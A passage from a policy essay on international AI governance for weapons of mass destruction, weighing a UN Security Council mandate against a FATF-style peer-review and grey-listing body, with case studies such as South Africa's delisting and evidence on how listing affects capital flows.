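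Since the Council adopted this resolution and an earlier one on sharing data, the use of biometrics against terrorism has become "increasingly widespread", according to CTED. It found that 118 of the 193 UN members had taken at least some steps towards this, Counter Terror Business reported in *Renewed capacity building needed in biometric use*. The technology was also getting cheaper and better, so the resolutions explain only part of the increase.

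Safeguards came later than the obligations and were weaker. According to Privacy International's *New Report on “The Use of Biometric Data to Identify Terrorists”*, Huszti-Orbán and Ní Aoláin (2020) warned in *Use of Biometric Data to Identify Terrorists* that states were likely to violate human rights law unless they built strong protections into the institutions that collect and use the data. Just Security's *The Use of Biometric Technologies for Counter Terrorism Purposes* reports that UN guidance from 2018 did not tell governments how to apply human rights standards to biometrics. Safeguards for passenger data were somewhat better. The Council had urged the International Civil Aviation Organization to write a standard for booking records, and in 2020 the organization adopted one that covers data protection and oversight. By then, states had been required to build the systems for more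 than two years.

### How far the Council's defenders are right

The Council has changed its language on human rights. Resolution 1373 mentioned them only in a passage on refugees. According to Ní Aoláin, Resolution 1624 of 2005 was the first counter-terrorism resolution in which the Council told states in an operative paragraph to respect human rights, although it had already made the point in a 2003 declaration. Such clauses are now routine, and they help a little because a government can no longer plausibly claim that the Council wants it to ignore human rights.

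But the human rights clauses are nearly always general, while the duties beside them are specific. Just Security's *A Post Mortem on UN Security Council Resolution 2482* found the same pattern in 2019, when the Council again attached a generic clause to requirements on passenger data. Ní Aoláin judged the practical effect of such clauses "minimal to non-existent", which may be slightly harsh, since lawyers can cite even a general clause in court. Still, an official designing a database learns nothing useful from an instruction to respect human rights.

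The CTC's practice has improved more than the wording of the resolutions. *The United Nations, Counter Terrorism, and Human Rights* (Foot 2016) concludes that the Council's counter-terrorism committees at first damaged the protection of rights, but paid more attention to rights after UN officials, campaigners and some middle-sized states argued that abuse was counterproductive. CTED added human rights staff and now meets civil society groups on some visits. In a speech to a biometrics conference, it urged governments to adopt clear frameworks based on human rights, with procedural safeguards (CTED 2019).

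The 2023 study found less progress in the countries themselves. Civil society groups still got no advance notice of CTED's assessments and could not tell how CTED weighed the effects of counter-terrorism laws on them.

The best defence of the Council is that repressive governments would have found another law to use. India had a notoriously broad terrorism act from 1985 to 1995, Turkey's main anti-terrorism law dates from 1991, and Saudi Arabia jailed critics long before 2014. Nobody has shown how many of the people prosecuted since 2001 would have stayed free without Resolution 1373.

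This defence is weaker for governments that did not set out to repress anyone. CSIS's *Counterterrorism Measures and Civil Society* describes laws that reduced the space for civil society "inadvertently or intentionally". A clear definition of terrorism could have prevented many of the inadvertent cases. The Council's order also helped governments that did mean to silence their critics, because they could present their laws as international obligations and use special powers unavailable under ordinary criminal law. The evidence supports the claim that the Council made repression easier and more respectable, but not that it was to blame for most of it.

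### How an AI mandate could go wrong

An AI mandate limited to weapons of mass destruction would be harder to misuse than Resolution 1373, because "chemical weapon" is much harder to stretch than "terrorism". The chemical and biological weapons conventions both describe what they ban. But Resolution 1540 does not define the weapons themselves, and national laws can define them broadly, as in the United States, where a pressure-cooker bomb legally counts as a weapon of mass destruction.

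The risk would be much greater if the Council followed Morocco's wording and covered AI in the hands of terrorist groups generally. States would then apply their existing definitions of terrorism. A government could also create an offence of "misusing AI against national security" and use it to prosecute someone for making a satirical video of the president. Morocco's suggestion would not require such prosecutions. Resolution 1373 did not require states to jail journalists either, but some did so under counter-terrorism laws passed after it.

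Monitoring of users is a problem even under a narrow mandate. The model text would have developers report "any attempt" to use a covered model for weapons within 72 hours, and a company can't report attempts it never looks for. Suppose that a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 really are trying to make a weapon. A filter catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would then flag

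100 × 0.99 = 99 real attackers, and about 100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 innocent people.

Only about one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous. The rest would include students, novelists and worried parents asking about household chemicals. If the law punished companies for missed reports but not for needless ones, many would report every flagged user to the police. In a country with broad terrorism laws, the police might take more interest in a dissident's other questions than in those about chemistry. A 2023 United Nations report by Ní Aoláin found that governments often justify intrusive technology as an exceptional measure but rarely keep its use exceptional.

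Access controls could shut out people with good reasons to use an AI model. The draft resolution would limit dangerous capabilities to users with a "legitimate purpose", and someone would have to judge which purposes qualify. A university virologist would probably get access, but an independent investigator looking into whether a government had gassed its own citizens might not, especially if that government issued the permits. Scientists without a well-known employer, or from countries under sanctions, would also have trouble getting access.

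Criminal liability could also discourage publication. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a paper on how bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. He got the licence, but his institution challenged the requirement. A court upheld it in 2013, finding that the exemption for basic scientific research did not apply. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. There were serious arguments for caution about the paper, but the case shows that non-proliferation law can apply to a journal article and that a research exemption may not protect a researcher. Anyone who publishes model weights would face similar uncertainty, with far less case law for guidance.

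### Safeguards worth putting in the text

A closed definition would do the most to keep an AI mandate from repeating the mistake of 2001. Saul's 2026 model definition of terrorism, reproduced by Tlhacoane (2026) in *Human Rights Council*, is a useful pattern. It requires a serious crime that intentionally causes death, serious injury or hostage-taking. The crime must also aim to terrorise people or unduly compel a government, have a substantial political or ideological purpose, and intentionally cause serious damage to a country or an international organisation. The definition excludes, among other things, protest that does not intentionally cause death or serious injury, and impartial humanitarian work. It also excludes acts intended to establish or restore democracy, which many governments would probably find hard to accept because rebels of all kinds claim that aim.

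The Council could use the same structure for AI, with a short list of forbidden acts followed by explicit exclusions. It could take its definitions of chemical and biological weapons from the conventions that ban them, and base its definition of nuclear weapons on the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism. It should avoid the terms "misuse" and "national security". The definition also has to be in a binding paragraph, because states have done little with the one in Resolution 1566, which they are free to ignore.

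An intent requirement would protect most people who publish research or software. The model text already limits the crime of supplying AI to those who know that the recipient wants a weapon. But the Council sets only a minimum, and a government could add a wider offence and claim that it was carrying out the resolution. An extra paragraph would make that claim harder. No government has proposed this wording:

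*Decides* that nothing in this resolution requires or justifies general monitoring of users, or criminal penalties for research, publication, journalism or protest by anyone who does not knowingly help to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

A regulator could still fine a developer that published forbidden weights, but nobody would go to prison for an honest mistake about what a model could do. The reporting duty should also be narrowed to cases where a human reviewer finds specific and credible evidence of an attempt. This would miss some attackers whom a wider search might catch, and it would not affect people who run open-weight models on their own computers, since nobody can monitor them.

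The paragraph would also work better than an exemption for "basic" research, because it depends on what people knowingly do rather than what kind of science they practise. Researchers would still have to secure dangerous model weights.

None of this helps someone whom the police detain for two years before trial, as Kappan's case shows. Detainees need a quick hearing before a judge who can see the evidence, and people refused access to a model need written reasons and an appeal. Courts can make a difference, and not only in cases like *Kadi*. In 2022 the European Court of Justice restricted the EU's passenger-data law, ruling out five-year storage of every traveller's records and the use of self-learning AI to pick out suspects. The 2023 study also lists Honduras, India, Kenya, Niger and Tunisia as countries where judges freed or acquitted unfairly accused human rights defenders. But judicial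 review is weakest where governments control the judges, and broad laws also do the most harm there.

Outside evidence can partly make up for weak courts. Reviewers should announce visits in advance and invite submissions from lawyers, scientists and journalists. They should accept these confidentially, because people who brief the Security Council have faced threats and reprisals. Campaign groups can exaggerate, so reviewers should check their claims against court records. Ní Aoláin also wants the effects on rights assessed before the Council votes on such rules. A few weeks would be enough to assess a short AI text. After an attack, the Council could vote first and require the assessment within six months.

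The reviewers' forms also need to change. The 1540 matrix lets reviewers mark a law that may be incomplete, but not one that goes too far. An AI matrix should let them mark both, so that a government that bans "harmful AI content" in the Council's name gets a question mark instead of an "X". The Committee would have to publish these entries without the state's consent, since the governments with the worst laws are the least likely to give it. Members that dislike outside criticism would resist this more than any change to the definitions, and sponsors who can't get both should settle for changing the definitions.

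## Peer review and grey-listing as an alternative to a Council mandate

Resolution 1540 binds every state, but the Security Council has never penalised one for neglecting it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. These standards are not legally binding, yet governments change their laws to stay off the FATF's grey list, partly because foreign banks take the list into account. A similar body for AI could review governments without a Council vote, but it would need some way to put the same pressure on them.

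### How a country gets on the list

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 (Lagarda and Verastegui, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Inter-American Development Bank, 2026). Within a year it published 40 Recommendations, which included making money laundering a crime and having banks check who their customers are. FATF now has about forty members, and only they decide what the Recommendations require. Nine regional bodies extend the standards to more than 200 jurisdictions, using the same or similar procedures, according to FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*.

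Experts from other countries review each government in what FATF calls a mutual evaluation. FATF's *5th Round Revised Methodology* has them grade laws and results separately. They give one grade for each Recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and eleven for effectiveness, including one for whether the authorities confiscate criminal money. The 1540 matrix has no comparable grades for effectiveness.

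FATF revised its criteria in October 2024 and amended its procedures again in June 2026. Under the 2024 criteria, a country qualifies for special review if its evaluation has any of these results:

- 15 or more Recommendations with one of the two lowest grades (the threshold used to be 20, according to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*);
- one of those grades on three or more of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions;
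- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the eleven outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- low effectiveness on six or more outcomes.

A member with direct knowledge of serious problems in a country can also nominate that country. The United States had Pakistan listed this way in 2018, and Pakistan stayed on the list until 2022. Refusing to join a regional body or to publish an evaluation also leads to a review.

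FATF gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits). Under its procedures, a least developed country above the $10 billion line avoids priority review only if members reach a consensus that it does not pose a significant risk. FATF (2024) announced a more lenient rule, under which least developed countries would not be prioritised unless members agreed that they posed such a risk.

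A country that qualifies usually has a year to fix its main problems, or two years if it is among the least developed. If it doesn't, reviewers agree an action plan with its government and ask for a high-level political commitment. FATF then names the country publicly on its grey list, which it updates every February, June and October. If the government won't commit or makes too little progress, FATF can put the country on its black list. It then asks its members to have their banks make extra checks and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.

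In October 2026, FATF's black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). In June, its grey list had 22 jurisdictions, including Kuwait, Kenya and the British Virgin Islands (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). FATF removed four of them in October and warned Vietnam about slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

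### South Africa, from evaluation to removal

FATF's reviewers visited South Africa in late 2019, and their 2021 evaluation led to the country's placement on the grey list, according to Acts Online's *South Africa Exits FATF Grey List Following AML/CFT Improvements* (2025). Parliament passed two amending laws in December 2022, but FATF still listed the country in February 2023 because most of the remaining problems concerned enforcement.

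The National Treasury's *Treasury on Financial Action Task Force progress update* (2025) reported that South Africa had addressed or largely addressed 20 of the 22 items in its action plan by February 2025. SAnews' *SA completes actions to exit greylist* (2025) reported that in June FATF judged that the country had substantially completed the rest, and ordered a visit to verify that the reforms had begun and would last. The visiting team met the deputy ministers of finance and justice at the end of July. FATF removed South Africa from the grey list on 24 October 2025, 32 months after listing it.

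In *Treasury on South Africa South Africa exiting FATF greylist* (2025), South Africa's National Treasury credited technical help from the European Union, Britain, the United States, Switzerland and the World Bank. The Treasury expected the next evaluation to start in the first half of 2026 and finish in October 2027, and warned that a poor result could put the country back on the greylist.

This process was more demanding than the 1540 Committee's reviews because passing new statutes was not enough and reviewers visited to check. It was also slow, taking almost six years from the first visit to removal from the grey list. FATF (2022) set a six-year cycle for its current round of evaluations, which it describes as shorter than before. On that schedule, a reviewer of AI controls would be assessing controls on models that were no longer in use.

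### What listing does to a country's money

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) gives the standard explanation of FATF's influence. Banks and investors treat the list as information about risk, some do less business with the listed country, and its government reforms to win them back. This works only if the assessor is credible and the country competes for capital. Morse also found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF's standard.

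How much grey-listing reduces capital inflows is less certain. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found a large effect. They also review Morse's estimate and four earlier studies, by Kudrle, by Farias and de Almeida, by Balakina and colleagues, and by Collin and colleagues, most of which found less of an effect.

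| Study | Data | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on their share of offshore banking |
| Farias and de Almeida (2014) | 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, 7 listed, 2000–2006 | Foreign direct investment lower by 0.3–0.4% of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | Yearly bank flows, 126 countries, 29 listed, 2000–2015 | Outflows up about 23% a year; no significant effect on inflows |
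| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Monthly payments over the SWIFT bank network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments to listed countries; no consistent effect on payments from them |
| Morse | Bank inflows, 39 countries, 10 listed, 2010–2015 | Down about 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly capital flows, 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Inflows down 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank transactions, capital flows and currency trading | Inflows down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

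Many things besides a listing can drive money away, such as a rise in American interest rates or a weak credit rating. Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a machine-learning method that picks the relevant factors from a long list instead of leaving the choice to the researchers. Their 7.6 per cent is a share of the country's GDP around the time of listing, not a percentage cut in inflows, and their charts show inflows recovering after the initial fall. They also found money leaving a few quarters before the announcement, which they attribute to local investors knowing more than foreign ones, though some of these countries may have been heading for trouble anyway.

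Lagarda and Verastegui compared flows around the listing with a machine-learning estimate of what they would otherwise have been. They also looked for a sudden change on the day FATF publishes its decision, and this second method gave a fall of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. Their estimates are smaller than the IMF paper's partly because the methods are meant to exclude changes that banks and investors had already made during the evaluation. They also found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflow returned after delisting, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed.

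For a country with a quarterly GDP of $100 billion, about the size of South Africa's, a fall of 2 per cent would be $2 billion a quarter. If the country recovered 40 to 70 per cent of that, it would still be short by $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter after doing everything FATF asked.

In an early working paper, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that cast doubt on whether markets explain FATF's influence. Governments may also reform because a listing is embarrassing, because powerful countries pressure them, or because the action plan comes with expert help. The IMF paper's figure is probably near the top of the plausible range, but there is fairly good evidence that listing reduces inflows to developing countries, and weaker evidence that governments reform because of the lost money.

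### Box-ticking, unequal treatment and lost bank accounts

None of these studies measures whether listing reduces crime, and Lagarda and Verastegui say that theirs does not. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. The estimate is old and rough, and the rules may deter some criminals without a seizure, but this was a poor result after more than two decades of FATF standards.

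One reason may be box-ticking. Lagarda and Verastegui cite work by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial but expensive compliance. FATF grades effectiveness to try to prevent this, and South Africa's case suggests that the grades help. But a ministry can also seek a better grade by opening many small prosecutions that don't affect serious criminals. An AI regulator could similarly seek one by inspecting many harmless developers.

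Poorer countries have more reason to complain about grey-listing than rich ones. Al-Jarani's *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* traces the rules on terrorist financing to an American-led effort that borrowed heavily from laws against drug cartels. No G7 country has been on the grey list, although FATF graded the United States non-compliant in 2016 on identifying the real owners of companies, which is very important for stopping money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui find that grey-listing reduces inflows mainly in emerging and developing economies, so even an impartial list would hurt them more.

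FATF expected its 2024 changes to the grey-listing criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. Tom Keatinge, quoted in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), wanted FATF to also hold international financial centres to higher standards. Monaco's listing in 2024 shows that wealthy countries can be listed too, though Monaco has little diplomatic weight.

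Charities have suffered too. Until 2016 FATF's Recommendation on non-profit organisations described them as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, which gave governments a respectable reason to restrict them. After a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey passed a law in 2020 that let the interior minister suspend charity officials. FATF later urged Turkey to supervise charities according to risk, and in 2023 it rewrote the Recommendation to require focused and proportionate measures. These were improvements, but they came many years after the first complaints.

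Banks can also do harm by avoiding customers they consider risky. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with banking, such as delayed transfers or closed accounts. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company that many Somalis abroad relied on to send money home. Somalia was not on the grey list, so the underlying rules can cause this damage without a listing. A listing adds to the damage by giving banks a simple reason to avoid a whole country.

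### What would play the banks' part for AI

FATF does not tell banks to avoid grey-listed countries or ask for extra checks. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) still encouraged firms to consider the list in their risk assessments, and the US Treasury's financial crimes office told American institutions in October 2026 to consider FATF's stance.

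Banks take FATF's grey list seriously because mistakes are expensive. HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. FATF could rely on national laws that already made banks responsible for whom they dealt with. AI companies have few comparable duties, so a similar list for AI would currently give most of them no reason to change.

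Restricting chip exports to grey-listed countries would put the most pressure on governments that want large data centres. Chip makers want to sell, so governments would have to apply that pressure through export licences, which the United States largely controls. Other countries would then see the list as part of American trade policy. Hatz describes O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, in which member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and jointly restrict essential inputs to states that stay out. Hatz also notes the criticism that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality.

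Cloud companies resemble banks more closely. A handful of them serve customers in most countries, and they already know who pays the bills. They could ask customers in a listed country for more proof of identity and purpose before renting out a large number of chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, which shows what the legal basis could look like. Extra checks would harm legitimate customers less than a ban, since a hospital, for example, could pass them.

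AI companies also restrict access to their models by country. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in 2024, and Anthropic extended its restrictions in 2025 to companies under majority Chinese ownership. Developers could similarly withhold their most capable biology features from countries with no working controls. But users there could switch to an open-weight model, which limits the pressure on their governments.

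For now, insurance looks like a weak way to enforce grey-listing. An insurer could charge a developer more for operating in a listed country, but several large American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, and higher premiums would not affect a developer without cover. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk of a man-made epidemic, which could cost more than the whole industry holds.

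Investors have little reason of their own to care whether a country screens DNA orders, because the harm from a dangerous order that screening missed would fall mostly on other people. They would care if grey-listing the country made it harder for a company to sell its products abroad.

DNA suppliers should be added to these five. They could check orders from listed countries more closely, which would put pressure on laboratories and biotechnology companies there to lobby their governments to fix the rules. The closer checks would also directly reduce the danger while the governments decided what to do.

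Almost all of these methods work best on countries that buy AI from others. The United States and China make their own, so a listing would do them little harm. FATF's grey-listing similarly works best on states that need foreign capital, but this limitation matters more for AI because most frontier developers are in those two countries. An AI list would be more useful against a country that hosts a careless cloud company or DNA supplier than against one that hosts a leading AI developer.

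The founding governments would therefore have to create the pressure by law. They could make their own cloud companies and DNA suppliers liable for failing to run reasonable checks on customers in listed countries. These companies would then have a reason to follow the list, as banks do.

### Proposals for an AI review body

Wasil and colleagues mention several proposals for international AI institutions that would set standards, monitor compliance or certify national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, comes closest to FATF, which it cites as a model along with the UN's aviation and shipping agencies. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could restrict exports of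 specialised chips to them.

The import ban would put pressure even on a country that makes its own AI, but it would be very hard to apply. Companies use AI to design, write and sell all sorts of things, and a customs officer can't tell whether a shirt's supply chain involved an uncertified model. A ban limited to AI services and biological design software would be easier to enforce. The proposal also applies to civilian AI in general, so its standards would have to cover many questions that a body concerned only with weapons of mass destruction could ignore.

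A narrower body would need perhaps ten standards, on testing, model weights, DNA screening, criminal law and so on.

### Who could start it

FATF began without Russia and China, which joined in 2003 and 2007 respectively. An AI body could therefore begin with a small group, but its membership would determine what pressure it could apply.

If China stayed out, the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and South Korea would still control most of the supply of advanced chips and closed models. They could apply plenty of pressure but would have less credibility, because China could call the list a tool of American rivalry and offer listed countries its own open-weight models. Inviting India, Brazil, Singapore and Kenya as founding members with full votes would help the group's credibility.

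The absence of the United States would be more damaging. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea have companies that the chip industry can't do without, but their governments would be unlikely to use that power against Washington's wishes. The group's main asset would be its markets, because American companies that want to sell in Europe, Japan and India would have to meet those countries' rules. This could work for testing and customer checks, though the White House might treat it as a trade dispute.

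Without both countries, the body could still run good reviews of its own members and of volunteers. It could do little about the largest models, so it should concentrate on DNA screening and small biological models, where many countries have companies or laboratories to regulate.

The G20, where Britain has promised to seek common AI standards, is one possible starting point, as a G7 summit was for FATF. The G20 includes both the United States and China but works by consensus, so a smaller group of its members would probably have to go first.

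### How the two instruments compare

| | Council mandate | FATF-style body |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Binding on adoption, but national laws take years | FATF had standards in under a year, but its first public list took eleven |
| Reach | All UN members at once | Starts small; FATF needed regional bodies to cover most of the world |
| Pressure | Sanctions in theory, rarely likely | Lost business, if companies have a reason to follow the list |
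| Legitimacy | Fifteen governments decide, under a Charter that all members accepted | A self-selected group decides, and others have no vote |
| Exposure to a veto | Any permanent member can block | No formal veto, but consensus rules allow obstruction |

FATF can also move fast when its members want it to. It issued special recommendations on terrorist financing in October 2001, within weeks of the September 11 attacks. An AI body could likewise revise its tests every year without amending a Council resolution.

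Despite the objections to its lawmaking, the Council arguably has a stronger claim to legitimacy than FATF, because UN members elect most of it. Most jurisdictions that follow FATF's standards have no vote on them, and they have little real freedom to refuse if refusing means losing their banking links. A FATF-style body would replace a legal obligation with economic pressure, which a small country may find no easier to resist.

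A single government has less power to block action in FATF than a permanent member has in the Security Council, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. A regional group of reviewers proposes most of FATF's steps, and once that group agrees, the full membership can change its proposal only by consensus, so one friendly government can't easily protect a country. But public statements still need consensus. In 2018 China and Saudi Arabia reportedly opposed listing Pakistan before dropping their objections. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has not blacklisted it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

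A consensus rule can also stop a technical body from acting. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates exports of arms and dual-use goods. An AI body should let a large majority, perhaps three-quarters, update its standards and grey-list a country. Big countries might refuse to join on those terms, but a consensus rule would let them block the listing of their allies.

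### Combining the two

The Council has already combined the two instruments against terrorism. In Resolution 1617 of July 2005, it "strongly urges" all states to implement FATF's Recommendations, and in Resolution 2462 of March 2019 it does the same for the revised Recommendations. Resolution 2462 also requires states to make terrorist financing a serious crime. FATF grades countries on whether they freeze the assets of people and organisations under Council sanctions. A government that ignores those sanctions may face no penalty from the Council but can still get a bad grade and eventually be grey-listed.

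For AI, the Council could limit binding duties to the criminal prohibitions and perhaps DNA screening, and urge states to meet the review body's standards for testing and securing models. The permanent members could veto the resolution, but not the later reviews and listings. Poorer countries would face fewer legal duties they cannot carry out, and the technical standards could change without another Council vote.

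This division of work has two problems. The duties that matter most for frontier models would be voluntary, so the United States and China could ignore them with little consequence. The Council would also lend its authority to rules that most of its members might not have written. It should endorse a dated version of the standards, rather than whatever the body adopts later, and review them when it renews the mandate. Russia may resist even that. It voted for Resolution 2462, but FATF has since suspended Russia's membership, which would give it reason to distrust a similar body.

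The review body should be set up before the Council acts, because the Council can hardly urge states to follow standards that don't exist. Its founding members should undergo review first and publish their results, including poor ones, because a grey list has little credibility if the countries behind it haven't been reviewed themselves. Countries with frontier developers would need a review every two years. Countries with no developers, large cloud hosts or DNA suppliers could be exempt from listing, much as FATF exempts some countries with small financial systems.

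Removal from the list also needs more care than FATF gives it. When FATF removed Monaco in October 2026, the country stayed on the European Union's separate list of high-risk countries until the European Commission decided otherwise (Brodie, 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*). The founders of an AI body should write their national rules so that extra checks on customers from a listed country end automatically on the day it leaves the list. Companies could still choose to avoid the country, but the law would no longer give them a reason to do so.
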